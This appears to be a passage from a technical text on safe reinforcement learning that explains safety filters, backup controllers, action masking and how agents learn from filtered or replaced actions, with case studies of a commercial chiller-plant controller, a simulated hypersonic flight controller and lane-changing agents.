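**A verified backup controller** can take over when no candidate passes, and the filter can also take it into account when checking candidates. Suppose the backup brakes at 8 m/s², while the agent can still only coast or brake at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s and 46 metres from the wall, coasting for a second leaves the car 26 metres away. Coasting passes because the backup needs 25 metres to stop. At 26 metres, neither candidate would leave the backup enough room, so both fail, and the backup takes over and stops the car 1 metre from the wall. Without the backup, the agent would have had to start braking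 at 50 metres.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) turns this idea into a general method. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step, then the backup for up to N steps. The action passes if the backup stays within the safe states and reaches a region where it can keep the system safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup acts now, which is safe because the previous check established that it could recover from the current state. If a check runs out of time, the filter can count it as a failure and use the backup.

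Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole. He trained a controller on runs of 200 steps and then used it for 1,000. In the longer runs, almost none of the states it visited were safe without the filter, while all of them were safe with it, although the cart travelled less far. The proof assumes known dynamics without randomness and does not strictly cover the experiment, which used an approximation of the cart's dynamics.

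A backup based on learned components gives a weaker guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model to predict whether the backup can recover, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. *RECREG* (2026) trains the backup itself alongside the agent, and early in training its filter may let unsafe actions through.

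Even a safe backup action can prevent the agent from finishing its task. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid and then placed new obstacles on its route. A filter that replaced each unsafe move with "stop" prevented collisions, but the agent stayed in front of the obstacle forever because it kept choosing the same blocked move.

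The alternative simulates the next few moves with the filter active and updates a temporary copy of the Q-values. Looking one step further ahead was enough to find a way around, and the routes averaged about 6% longer than the shortest. The simple "stop" rule did better in a second test, where a closed gate opened at the third step, because the agent waited at the gate and then took the shortest route.

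**A random verified action** is useful only if the agent has checked just part of its action set, because otherwise there are no verified actions left to choose from. Krasowski and colleagues note that finding the verified actions can take too long in complex situations, which leaves a backup controller as the only option. Random replacements also affect what the agent learns, as discussed in the next section.

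**Choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted risk** is easy to implement because such a candidate always exists, but the chosen action is still dangerous. An undiscounted estimate of the probability of failure may not help to limit the damage either. For the car 40 metres from the wall with only gentle brakes, coasting and braking both have a risk of 100%, although braking reduces the crash speed from 20 m/s to 9 m/s. A critic that estimates the severity of the harm could rank braking above coasting.

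The insulin controller of Liu and colleagues uses this fallback when every dose exceeds its risk limit. The controller is designed to choose a dose above the limit only in that case, and predicted risk was above the limit on almost half of all steps, so the fallback was probably in use about that often. If so, it is a large part of the controller and needs as much testing as the rule for choosing among acceptable doses.

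**Fresh sampling** works if the first list missed the safe actions by chance. If 10% of proposals are safe, the agent needs ten further draws on average to find one. More draws won't help if the state is no longer viable. The system also keeps moving while the agent searches. Zhong and colleagues found that generating and evaluating 16 candidates took about 0.6 seconds on a robot's onboard computer, and a car at 20 m/s would travel 12 metres in that time.

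Zhong and colleagues therefore put sampling third in a sequence of four fallbacks. The robot first stops, using a braking manoeuvre that the designer has verified in advance. It then backs up to the last state in which a candidate passed. Next, it samples a larger and more varied list of candidates, and finally it asks a person to take over. This order is sensible because a robot that has stopped safely has time for the other steps.

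**Handing control to an older system** is attractive in industry, where a conventional controller is often already in place. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an agent that managed cooling in two commercial buildings returned control to the existing system when it had no safe action. But an older system that has long run normally may still be unable to recover from some states the agent hands over. In the original study, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), both the agent and the existing system broke the limits at times when the limits were too tight.

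A human operator also needs time to react. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, a car at 20 m/s travels 30 metres before it starts to brake. Stopping with full brakes takes another 25 metres, so the filter would have to hand over control at least 55 metres from the wall.

### A hypersonic flight controller

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its controller must keep it in states from which it can continue flying within its limits. In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, Rastgoftar (2026) built such a controller for a simulated aircraft cruising at 2,500 m/s, about eight times the speed of sound, at an altitude of 35 kilometres.

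The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. Rastgoftar divided the possible values into about 10,000 cells and gave the agent 20 actions, which combine five angles of attack (from 3° to 15°) with four throttle settings (from 25% to 100%). The hard limits cover air pressure on the vehicle, aerodynamic load, heating and speed, which must stay between Mach 4 and Mach 15.

Before training, a program removes the cells that are not viable under the hard limits, using the same procedure as for a shield. Each remaining cell has between 1 and 20 accepted actions, with fewer near the limits. The agent uses tabular Q-learning and considers only accepted actions when choosing an action and computing Bellman targets. To avoid abrupt changes in the controls, it chooses among the accepted actions closest to its previous one.

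The reward encourages the agent to stay within 8 kilometres of the cruising altitude, 800 m/s of the cruising speed and 5° of level flight. The aircraft can leave this region without failing, and the agent then earns reward for returning. Training episodes last up to 400 steps. Each one starts where the last one ended, or from normal cruise if the aircraft broke a hard limit.

Rastgoftar reports one simulated flight that began with the flight-path angle outside the desired region. The aircraft returned to the region, stayed there for the rest of the simulation and broke no hard limit. This shows that the method can work, but not how reliably. Rastgoftar does not compare the method with an unfiltered agent or a one-step check, and does not report how many hard-limit violations occurred during training.

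The induction proof also does not fully apply to the aircraft, because the program tests each action from only one representative state per cell. Suppose a cell in the braking example contains all distances from 47 to 55 metres at 20 m/s, and its representative is 51 metres. Braking at 4 m/s², a car at 51 metres stops in time, so the program keeps the cell, even though a car at 47 metres would hit the wall at about 5 m/s.

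Liniger and Lygeros avoid this error by treating the difference between the real state and the grid point as a disturbance chosen by an opponent. They keep a grid point only if the car can stay on the track whatever the opponent does. If the model is accurate, their guarantee covers every state in the surrounding cell. In simulations and on a real miniature track, this stricter test led to safer driving and slightly slower laps.

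## How the agent learns from filtered choices

A filter decides which actions the system carries out, but the agent also needs Q-values that account for the filter. Ordinary Q-learning does not always produce them, because each Bellman target contains a maximum over the actions in the next state. If that maximum includes actions the filter would block, the target counts rewards the agent can never collect.

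### Three places for the filter

Krasowski and colleagues describe how to build action masking into a DQN. The mask enters the algorithm in three places:

1. **Exploration.** When the agent acts at random, it draws only from the permitted actions.
2. **Greedy choice.** Otherwise, it takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value.
3. **Bellman target.** When it updates its estimates, it takes the maximum only over the actions permitted in the next state.

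If A is the full list of actions and A_safe(s′) contains those that pass the check in the next state s′, the two possible targets are

unmasked: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), over all a′ in A

masked: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), over all a′ in A_safe(s′)

Applying the mask in the first two places protects the system. Leaving it out of the target leads the agent to make worse choices but causes no safety violation, so a designer may not notice the mistake.

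The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep sampling every action in every state, which filtering prevents. The masked target also resolves this conflict. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that masking turns the original problem into a new Markov decision process without the unsafe actions. Q-learning with a masked target is ordinary Q-learning on this smaller problem, so the agent only has to keep sampling the permitted actions.

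This argument requires the mask to depend only on the state. In the water tank example, the valve must keep each setting for three seconds, so whether the agent may close the valve depends on when the setting last changed. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add the shield's memory to the agent's state. Without it, the agent would average together situations that permit different actions.

A DQN needs a mask for the next state of every transition in a training batch. The program can compute each mask once and store it in the replay buffer, but stored masks become outdated if the filter is a safety critic that is still learning. If the agent samples new candidate actions for each decision, the program must also sample and check new candidates when it computes the target. If no action passes the filter in the next state, the target should use the value of the fallback action, since the system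 would execute that action.

### An example with two states

Suppose an agent can go left or right from its first state. Going left pays 2 and ends the episode. Going right pays 0 and leads to a second state, where a permitted action pays 1 and ends the episode. The second state also has a forbidden action. The agent has never tried it, but its estimated value is 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the targets for going right are

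unmasked: 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

masked: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Going left is worth 2. With the unmasked target, the agent goes right, the filter blocks the forbidden action, and the agent gets the reward of 1 instead, which is worth 0.9 from the first state. With the masked target, the agent goes left and receives 2.

The agent never tries an action that the filter blocks, so if it overestimates the action's value, the estimate can stay too high indefinitely. The same can happen to an agent that learns only from logs.

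The starting values in a table can also cause this error, just as a neural network's extrapolation can. If all estimates start at 0 and rewards are never negative, a blocked action keeps its estimate of 0 and does no harm. But if every step gives a reward of -1, that 0 is higher than the estimate for any action the agent has tried. The unmasked target then draws the agent toward states where the filter blocks actions, which are often the states closest to danger.

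The estimate of 5 could also be correct, since a forbidden action may well yield a high return. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions may be changed before execution. It proves that tabular Q-learning with an unmasked maximum, updated with the executed actions, converges to the values of the problem without a filter. The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A human supervisor who sometimes fails to intervene could allow this, but a filter that always blocks the same action does not.

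Ignoring the filter can be an advantage. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent that learns this way has no incentive to evade interventions. Ignoring the filter also suits training with a supervisor who will later be absent, because the agent should not learn to rely on being corrected. When the filter is permanent, however, the values of the unfiltered problem are wrong, and the agent in the example still moves right.

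### Adding the filter after training

A designer might train an agent in a simulator without a filter and add one when the system is deployed. Suppose the forbidden action gives a reward of 5 in the simulator. The agent learns that going right is worth 4.5, which is correct there. After deployment, the filter blocks the forbidden action in the second state but still allows going right in the first, since that action is itself safe. The agent makes the same mistake as before, going right and receiving 0.9 instead of 2.

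*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) calls adding the filter only after training "safe policy extraction" and shows that it may not find the best safe policy. In the paper's counterexample, the path with the highest return, 3, passes through an unsafe state. An agent trained without the constraint heads for that path, and the filter then diverts it to a safe ending worth 1. An agent trained with the masked target takes a different path from the start and receives 2.

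An extended version of the example had up to ten misleading branches, most of which appeared to offer a high return but led through an unsafe state. The baseline was ordinary Q-learning with an infinite penalty for entering an unsafe state. Learning with the masked target needed 25% fewer samples than the baseline to find the best policy with one branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten. The comparison favours the masked agent in one respect, because its mask excluded unsafe actions from the start, while the other agent had to learn which actions were unsafe.

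Their larger experiment concerned lane changes on a simulated motorway. The agent could stay in its lane, move left or move right, and its reward was higher the closer the car was to its desired speed. A separate controller handled acceleration and the distance to the car in front. The agent had to follow three rules:

- **Safety.** It could not make an unsafe lane change or leave the road.
- **Keeping right.** It had to move right when there was a gap of at least 10 seconds both in its own lane and in the lane to its right.
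- **Comfort.** It could change lanes at most twice in 10 seconds.

The comfort rule depends on future actions as well as the current one. Kalweit and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the number of lane changes over the next h steps:

J_h(s, a) = j + J_{h−1}(s′, a*)

Here j is 1 if the current action is a lane change and 0 otherwise, and a* is the permitted action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The prediction covers five two-second steps. If the agent changes lanes now and the network predicts 1.2 changes over the remaining four steps, the total is 2.2 and the mask removes the action. The fixed horizon makes a discount unnecessary, so the designer can state the limit as a number of lane changes.

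This part of the mask changes as the agent learns, so the ordinary convergence proof for Q-learning does not apply. Kalweit and colleagues give a separate proof for policy iteration, a related method that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy.

All the agents learned from the same 500,000 recorded transitions, and each method had ten training runs. Only the DQN with the masked target obeyed all the rules at every step. It also drove fast and had the lowest variance. The agent that applied the rules only after training performed worst and never changed lanes in any run. The two-state example shows why such an agent can do badly, but Kalweit and colleagues do not establish why this one failed so completely.

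They also trained the masked DQN on about 20,000 transitions recorded from real German motorway traffic and tested it in the simulator. With 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, it did as well as the masked agent trained in simulation, though the difference was larger in heavier traffic. It still outperformed the agent trained in the simulator and given the rules only after training.

### Four ways to record a replaced action

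With action replacement, the executed action can differ from the agent's choice, which never happens with action masking, so the designer has to decide which of the two the agent should learn from. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record, all of which contain the next state and basic reward that followed the executed action.

Suppose the agent in the second state proposes the forbidden action, and the filter executes the permitted one, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The table shows what a DQN learns from this step if the designer sets a penalty of 0.5 for blocked proposals.

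| What the agent records | Stored action and reward | Estimate for forbidden action | Estimate for permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Forbidden, 1 | Moves towards 1 | No direct update |
| Proposed action with penalty | Forbidden, 0.5 | Moves towards 0.5 | No direct update |
| Executed action | Permitted, 1 | No direct update | Moves towards 1 |
| Both | Forbidden, 0.5, and permitted, 1 | Moves towards 0.5 | Moves towards 1 |

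**Recording the proposed action** treats the filter as part of the environment. The DQN learns what happens when it proposes the forbidden action while the filter is on. This corrects the estimate of 5, so even an unmasked target for going right eventually falls to 0.9, and the agent goes left. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning accounts for interventions if it observes the action before it is modified.

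However, the forbidden and permitted actions now both have a value of 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the permitted one. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield always replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, but it means the shield has to stay on after training.

**Adding a penalty** for blocked proposals breaks the tie. The forbidden action's estimated value falls to 0.5, so the agent learns to propose the permitted one. If the replacement always comes from the agent's own list, any positive penalty is enough once the estimates are accurate, because a blocked proposal is worth at most the value of the best permitted action minus the penalty. If a backup controller can act outside the list, for example by braking harder than the agent can, being overruled may bring more reward than proposing a permitted action, and the penalty has to exceed the difference. The penalty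 also lowers the value of states where the filter blocks every action on the list, so the agent learns to avoid them.

**Recording the executed action** lets the DQN learn what the permitted action did. Krasowski and colleagues consider this a better fit for off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions they did not choose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends that the critic learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal. But the estimate for the forbidden action stays at 5, so the agent will go right again unless this method is combined with the masked target.

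Recording both the rejected action and the executed action gives the DQN two training examples from one step. Alshiekh and colleagues extend this to agents that submit a ranked list of actions. If the shield rejects all three actions on a list and executes a fourth, the agent can make four updates, one for each action.

What the agent records matters more if the filter picks replacements at random. Suppose the second state has another permitted action, which gives a reward of 0. A blocked proposal then earns 0.5 on average. If the agent records its proposals, it learns that proposing the forbidden action earns 0.5 and comes to prefer the permitted action that gives a reward of 1. If it records only executed actions, it learns the correct values of both permitted actions, but its estimate for the forbidden action stays at 5. An agent that chooses before the filter acts will therefore propose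 the forbidden action every time, and because the filter replaces it at random, the agent's average reward will stay at 0.5 however long it trains.

In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, adding a penalty improved training.

A masked agent never proposes a blocked action, but it can still learn from the mask. In one experiment in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents playing a two-player version of Snake updated the Q-values of the actions the shield blocked as well as the one they executed, with a reward of −100 for each blocked action. This helped them learn. When the shield was removed after training, agents that had trained with it but without this feedback broke the safety rules more often than agents that had never had a shield, because they had not learned which actions were dangerous.

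Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, also train a DQN on rejected actions. They add a second term, based on a classification technique, to its loss function. In their experiments, the agent hit the constraints less often during training and approached the best policy sooner than a standard DQN.

### When the filter picks the nearest safe action

Action projection replaces an unsafe choice with the nearest safe action, which may be far from the best safe action. Suppose a valve has five settings with these Q-values, and settings 4 and 5 are unsafe:

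| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

The agent prefers setting 4. Projection replaces it with setting 3, which is worth 2, although setting 2 is also safe and is worth 6.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that, for continuous controls, the best safe policy picks the safe action with the best Q-value, provided the Q-values are correct for all safe actions. Choosing from all actions and then projecting the choice onto the safe set gives the same result if the choice was already safe, but may give a worse one if it was not.

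The agent searches for the best Q-value only among the safe actions, and the Bellman target uses the same restriction. With a finite action set, this is action masking with a masked target. SARSA's target needs no mask because it uses the action the agent takes next, which is already safe if the agent chooses only from safe actions.

Gros and colleagues call projection detrimental to Q-learning, but they show only that it can lose reward. They say that the size of the loss depends on the problem, and they do not investigate it. Their only simulation used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. They found that projection is compatible with correct learning in such methods if the algorithm computes its updates in a suitable way.

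This criticism also applies to agents that learn without taking the projection into account. If the valve agent instead records the settings it proposes, its estimated values for settings 4 and 5 fall to 2, because both proposals lead to setting 3. Setting 2 then has the highest estimated value, and the agent proposes it without correction. The drawback is that the agent has to propose the unsafe settings often enough to learn that they bring no advantage.

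### Several proposals, one executed action

In this example, the agent has separate estimates for settings 3, 4 and 5, even though all three result in the same executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The paper studies it in actor-critic methods, where one network (the actor) chooses a continuous action and another (the critic) estimates its value.

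Suppose a drone's filter limits thrust to 60% and the best thrust is 50%. Proposals of 70%, 80% and 90% all result in 60%, so they lead to the same next state and reward. A critic that learns from proposed actions should give them all the same value, so its estimates are flat above 60%. Many actors improve by following the slope of the critic's estimates. At 90% that slope is zero, so an actor proposing 90% gets no signal to reduce the thrust.

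If the filter is instead part of the actor, the critic only has to evaluate safe actions, but the algorithm has to calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action. If the filter lowers both 90% and 89% to 60%, the calculated slope is zero and the actor does not change.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is in the environment or inside the actor, but learning can still differ. One method they tested was TD3, an actor-critic method that outputs a single action for each state. It clearly did better with the filter in the environment on three of four simulated tasks, and the results were similar on the fourth, balancing a pendulum. The researchers explain that an imperfect critic's value estimates are rarely completely flat, so with the filter in the environment the actor may still find a slope to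 follow, whereas a filter inside the actor always removes that slope.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

This penalty makes a thrust of 90% worse than 80%, and 80% worse than 70%, so training can move the actor back to the safe range. If the filter is inside the actor, the designer can add a similar term to the actor's loss or train a separate critic to predict future penalties. At least one of these versions always matched or beat the penalized version with the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

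A DQN is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the values of its listed actions instead of following slopes between them. Once it has tried a thrust of 50%, it can switch directly from 90% to 50%. For a DQN, aliasing mainly wastes experience and creates ties. If a filter replaces ten actions with "stop", a DQN that records its proposals has to learn the value of stopping eleven times. If stopping is also the best option, all eleven actions are tied and the agent may keep proposing unsafe ones, which raises the intervention rate. A fixed penalty for each blocked proposal breaks the tie and needs no measure of distance between actions.

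### Weighting the target towards a safe policy

All these methods need a filter that identifies permitted actions, but sometimes the designer has only a controller known to behave safely or records of safe operation. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) uses either of these to replace the hard mask in the Bellman target with weights.

Training starts with a behaviour policy π_b, which chooses actions at random but is assumed to keep the system in safe states. It does not have to be good at the task. The agent collects all its training data with this policy, or learns from records of safe operation, so it never has to explore an unsafe state. But it also never sees what unsafe actions do, so it may overestimate their values, as in the two-state example.

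The target therefore charges the agent for departing from the behaviour policy. For the next state, it uses the highest value that any policy π can achieve on

average Q-value under π − λ × KL( π ‖ π̃_b )

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets the price of the difference. The formula uses a smoothed behaviour policy,

π̃_b(a | s) = (1 − η) × π_b(a | s) + η / n

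where n is the number of actions and η is between 0 and 1. Smoothing gives every action a positive probability, because the KL divergence would otherwise be undefined or infinite for some policies. The maximum then has an exact solution, and the target becomes

r + γ × λ × ln Σ π̃_b(a′ | s′) × exp( Q(s′, a′) / λ )

where the sum is over all actions a′ in the next state. If that state ends the episode, the target is the reward alone.

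An action with probability p under the smoothed policy contributes as if its Q-value were λ × ln(1/p) lower. Suppose the behaviour policy in the two-state example never takes the forbidden action, and η = 0.02. The smoothed policy then gives the permitted action a probability of 99% and the forbidden action 1%. With λ = 1, the forbidden action's estimate of 5 counts as about 0.4. The table shows how the target for going right depends on λ.

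| λ | Weighted value of second state | Target for going right | Better action in first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.54 | 4.09 | Right |
| 0.5 | 2.71 | 2.44 | Right |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.29 | Left |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.94 | Left |

When λ is very large, the target approaches an average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the smoothed behaviour policy takes each action. The agent then mostly evaluates that policy and has little room to improve on it. When λ is close to 0, the target approaches the ordinary unmasked maximum, because smoothing has given even the forbidden action some weight. Without smoothing, it would approach the maximum over the actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes. That maximum equals the masked target if the policy takes every permitted action and no others.

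If the behaviour policy is uniform, the method becomes soft Q-learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. The two methods' targets differ only by a constant, which does not affect the policy in a task that never ends. A uniform policy contains no information about safety, so all the protection comes from the behaviour policy. Unlike batch-constrained Q-learning, this method gives unusual actions less weight but does not exclude them.

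After training, the best policy for this target chooses each action with a probability proportional to

π̃_b(a | s) × exp( Q(s, a) / λ )

This method can still choose forbidden actions. In the second state with λ = 1, for example, the policy would take the forbidden action 36% of the time if its estimate were still 5. Lim and colleagues point out that smoothing does not affect safety during data collection, because the agent then uses the original behaviour policy. The final policy lacks that protection, so a system with a strict safety rule would still need to check each action before taking it.

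#### FrozenLake

Lim and colleagues first tested the method on FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a hole. They tried two behaviour policies, a hand-written one that never stepped into a hole and one learned from safe records. They also ran ordinary Q-learning with both for comparison.

Both methods outperformed the behaviour policies. The new method learned faster and its results varied less between runs. It also gave lower values to states near holes. Lim and colleagues say ordinary Q-learning overestimated those values.

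The FrozenLake experiment was a mild test of the problem in the two-state example. The agents never tried the unsafe actions, so the estimates for those actions stayed at 0. Because FrozenLake has no negative rewards, these estimates could not inflate an unmasked maximum.

#### CartPole

The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps, with a reward of 1 per step. An episode ended early if the pole tilted more than 12 degrees, and Lim and colleagues counted any tilt above 9 degrees as unsafe. The behaviour policies were neural networks trained either to imitate a conventional controller or to reproduce its safe records. The agent could only push the cart left or right in one version of the task, but could apply any force within a range in the other.

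For continuous forces, the sum in the target becomes an integral, which the program estimates from N actions sampled from the smoothed behaviour policy:

r + γ × λ × ln( (1/N) × Σ exp( Q(s′, aᵢ) / λ ) )

A second network then learns to choose actions with high Q-values that the behaviour policy is also likely to take.

With two actions, the method consistently reached the best possible performance with both kinds of behaviour policy. Most of the alternatives, which included DQN and batch-constrained Q-learning, failed or were unstable. The method also learned steadily with continuous forces and the policy that imitated the controller. In all these settings, its Q-values were close to the returns the agent obtained, while those of the other methods were often too high, too low or nearly the same in every state.

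The method did poorly when the forces were continuous and the behaviour policy was learned from safe records. Its returns were low, its Q-values no longer matched the actual returns, and the agent was too cautious. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the behaviour policy. Some other methods did better because they could extrapolate beyond the recorded actions, which this method is designed to discourage.

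To compare safety fairly, Lim and colleagues grouped agents by the return they achieved. At most levels of return, their method kept the pole closer to upright and let it tilt beyond 9 degrees in a smaller share of episodes. That share was not always zero, even though the method is meant to exclude unsafe states from training. Data collection is safe if the behaviour policy stays within the safe states, but the policy learned from that data can still leave them.

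## Filtering in cooling plants, power grids and driving

A cooling controller, a power-grid controller and several lane-changing agents show how the parts of a filtered decision work together. Only the cooling controller has run on real equipment. The power-grid results come from a simulator, and the driving results from simulated traffic or from recordings, where the other cars cannot react to the agent.

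### A controller for chiller plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, ran at two sites. One was a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

A chiller plant pumps cold water around a building to absorb heat. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move the heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Fixed rules normally determine which machines run and how hard. The agent took over most of these decisions and made a new one every five minutes.

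Each action consists of 12 settings, such as the target temperature of each chiller, the flow of water to the towers and the number of pumps running. The reward is the negative of the energy used. The agent must respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 limits on sensor readings. A program can check the settings directly, but the readings also depend on the weather and how much cooling the building needs, so the agent has to predict them.

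One decision runs as follows.

1. **Generate candidates.** The program tries several values for each setting, most of them close to the current one. Four values for each continuous setting would give about 10 million combinations, so the program applies the limits on settings as it builds each candidate. For example, if a limit rules out running three chillers with one pump, the program drops that pair before trying it with every possible temperature. About 100,000 valid candidates remain, and the program randomly thins any longer list to roughly that number.
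2. **Predict.** Ten neural networks each predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 readings will reach.
3. **Filter.** The program drops every candidate with a predicted reading that comes within one standard deviation of its limit, measured across the ten networks.
4. **Choose.** It adds one standard deviation to each survivor's predicted power use and picks the candidate with the lowest total.
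5. **Execute.** The building's management system receives the settings, runs its own safety checks and may still change the action.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C), and three candidates remain after step 1:

| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature | With margin | Predicted power | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0 ± 0.4°F | 44.4°F | 610 ± 10 kW | 620 kW |
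| B | 44.6 ± 0.6°F | 45.2°F | 560 ± 10 kW | 570 kW |
| C | 43.5 ± 0.3°F | 43.8°F | 600 ± 35 kW | 635 kW |

B would use the least power, but the filter removes it. C has a lower predicted power use than A, but the networks' predictions vary more for C, so the agent chooses A.

The agent explores on 5% of steps. On those steps, it subtracts the standard deviation from the predicted power instead of adding it, which lowers C's total to 565 kW and A's to 600 kW. It then picks a candidate at random, with a preference for low totals. Subtracting the standard deviation favours candidates with uncertain power, such as C, because the agent would learn more from trying them. Uncertainty about temperature still counts against a candidate, so B stays excluded.

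A margin of one standard deviation is fairly thin. If the networks' disagreement matched their real error, and the errors followed a bell curve, a candidate exactly at the margin would break the limit about 16% of the time. The team accepted some risk because the building managers tolerated small, occasional violations of the limits on readings.

### Learning from observed outcomes

The cooling agent is trained on measured outcomes instead of Bellman targets. For each recorded step, the energy target is the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. For a reading with an upper limit, the target is the highest value it reached over the following steps. If the supply water measured 43, 44.5 and 44°F over the next three steps, the target is 44.5°F.

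The team gives several reasons for this choice. Building managers find a fixed horizon easier to understand than a discount factor. Highest and lowest values are awkward to build up from one step to the next, and learning about one policy from another policy's logs is often unreliable. Bellman targets would also have required a search over candidates for every training example. A month of data contains about 10,000 examples, so with 100,000 candidates each, a single pass would require about a billion evaluations.

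The target contains no maximum, so the team did not have to decide whether to mask it. The recorded outcomes already include the effects of any filtering in the following 15 minutes. The disadvantage is that the estimates describe what happened under the policies that produced the data, and those policies may be far from the best one. The agent improved on them gradually. The team retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far, and the agent used the new estimates to choose its next actions.

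A 15-minute horizon also misses slower effects. The chillers were allowed to switch on or off at most once every two hours, so before stopping one, the agent would have had to know that the others could meet demand for the next two hours. The team instead set the number of running chillers with hand-written rules based on past data and expert advice.

### When the predictions ignored the action

The old controller's records were poor training data because the controller followed fixed rules and many settings hardly ever changed. The networks could predict its results well from the weather and the building's demand alone, and at first they often did not use the settings.

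This would disable a filter, because if the predicted water temperature is the same for every candidate setting, the filter must pass all of them or none, regardless of their real effects. Ordinary test error does not reveal the fault, since the predictions are accurate for the old controller's actions.

The team therefore wrote tests that changed one setting at a time and compared the change in the prediction with the change that engineers expected. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling, but less when it needs 800. (A ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed.) Most of the improvement came from giving each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. The agent had also tried a wider range of settings than the old controller, so the team trained only on the agent's data and discarded the old controller's, even though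 there was about ten times more of it.

### The live trials

Each trial lasted three months. The agent and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and the same weekly pattern of demand. The team discarded the first two hours of data after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

The agent used about 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the old controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger at a typical plant. The agent saved the most in cool weather and at low loads. In hot weather the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves the agent fewer choices. Its savings grew during the trial, but the team could not separate the effect of extra data from those of software fixes and cooler autumn weather.

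Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder, which used more power there but let the chillers use less. The agent also learned to correct for a faulty sensor. When a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F too high, the agent set the chiller's target to 47°F and got supply water at 45°F, the limit. A fixed rule against chiller targets above 45°F would have rejected this action. But the correction relies on the supply thermometer, and if that one drifted, the agent would keep its reading within the limit even when the water was too warm.

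The alternating days make this good evidence that the whole controller saved energy. The team could not measure how much the filter contributed or how much it increased energy use, because the trials were too short to test versions with parts removed.

### Limits, adjustments and handing back control

In the trial for which the team reports results for each limit, the agent kept the readings within bounds most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. That standard is reasonable for office comfort, but not for a system in which one violation could be catastrophic.

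The limits were difficult to write down. Building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Some limits conflicted, and sometimes the filter rejected every candidate action. At other times, the old controller took sensible actions that the agent's limits prohibited. The team compared the two controllers' decisions to find these false rejections and worked with Trane to relax the limits responsible. The filter in use at the end of the trials was partly the result of months of manual correction.

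The old controller was always available as a fallback. It took over automatically if the agent produced no action or broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. Trane or the DeepMind and Google team could also switch the agent off by hand. A Trane operator had to flip a switch to return control to the agent, which prevented the plant from alternating rapidly between the two controllers and gave people a chance to find the cause of the handover.

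### Cooling projects elsewhere

Other organisations have used reinforcement learning in working buildings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a system that the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS launched with the Vector Institute, an AI research centre. The system is intended mainly for data centres, and cooling accounts for about 40% of the energy used at these sites. The review also describes agents that took control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning in a 15,000-square-metre building in Northern Europe in 2020. Before the agents took over, engineers built a simulation of the building and calibrated it against measured energy use. The building was already efficient, which left less room for savings.

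*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) presents a case study of chillers at an Australian university. The agent delivered 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity, compared with 8.03 for a rule-based controller, and matched the demand for cooling more closely. Water temperatures were similar. However, the agent more often ran chillers below their minimum load, for short periods when the campus needed little cooling. An average over all hours would hide these violations because they occur only in this unusual condition.

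### Simulating the best candidates on a power grid

The cooling agent had to learn to predict the effects of its actions because the team had no accurate simulator of the plants. Grid operators often have a simulator, and *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses one to check candidate actions directly.

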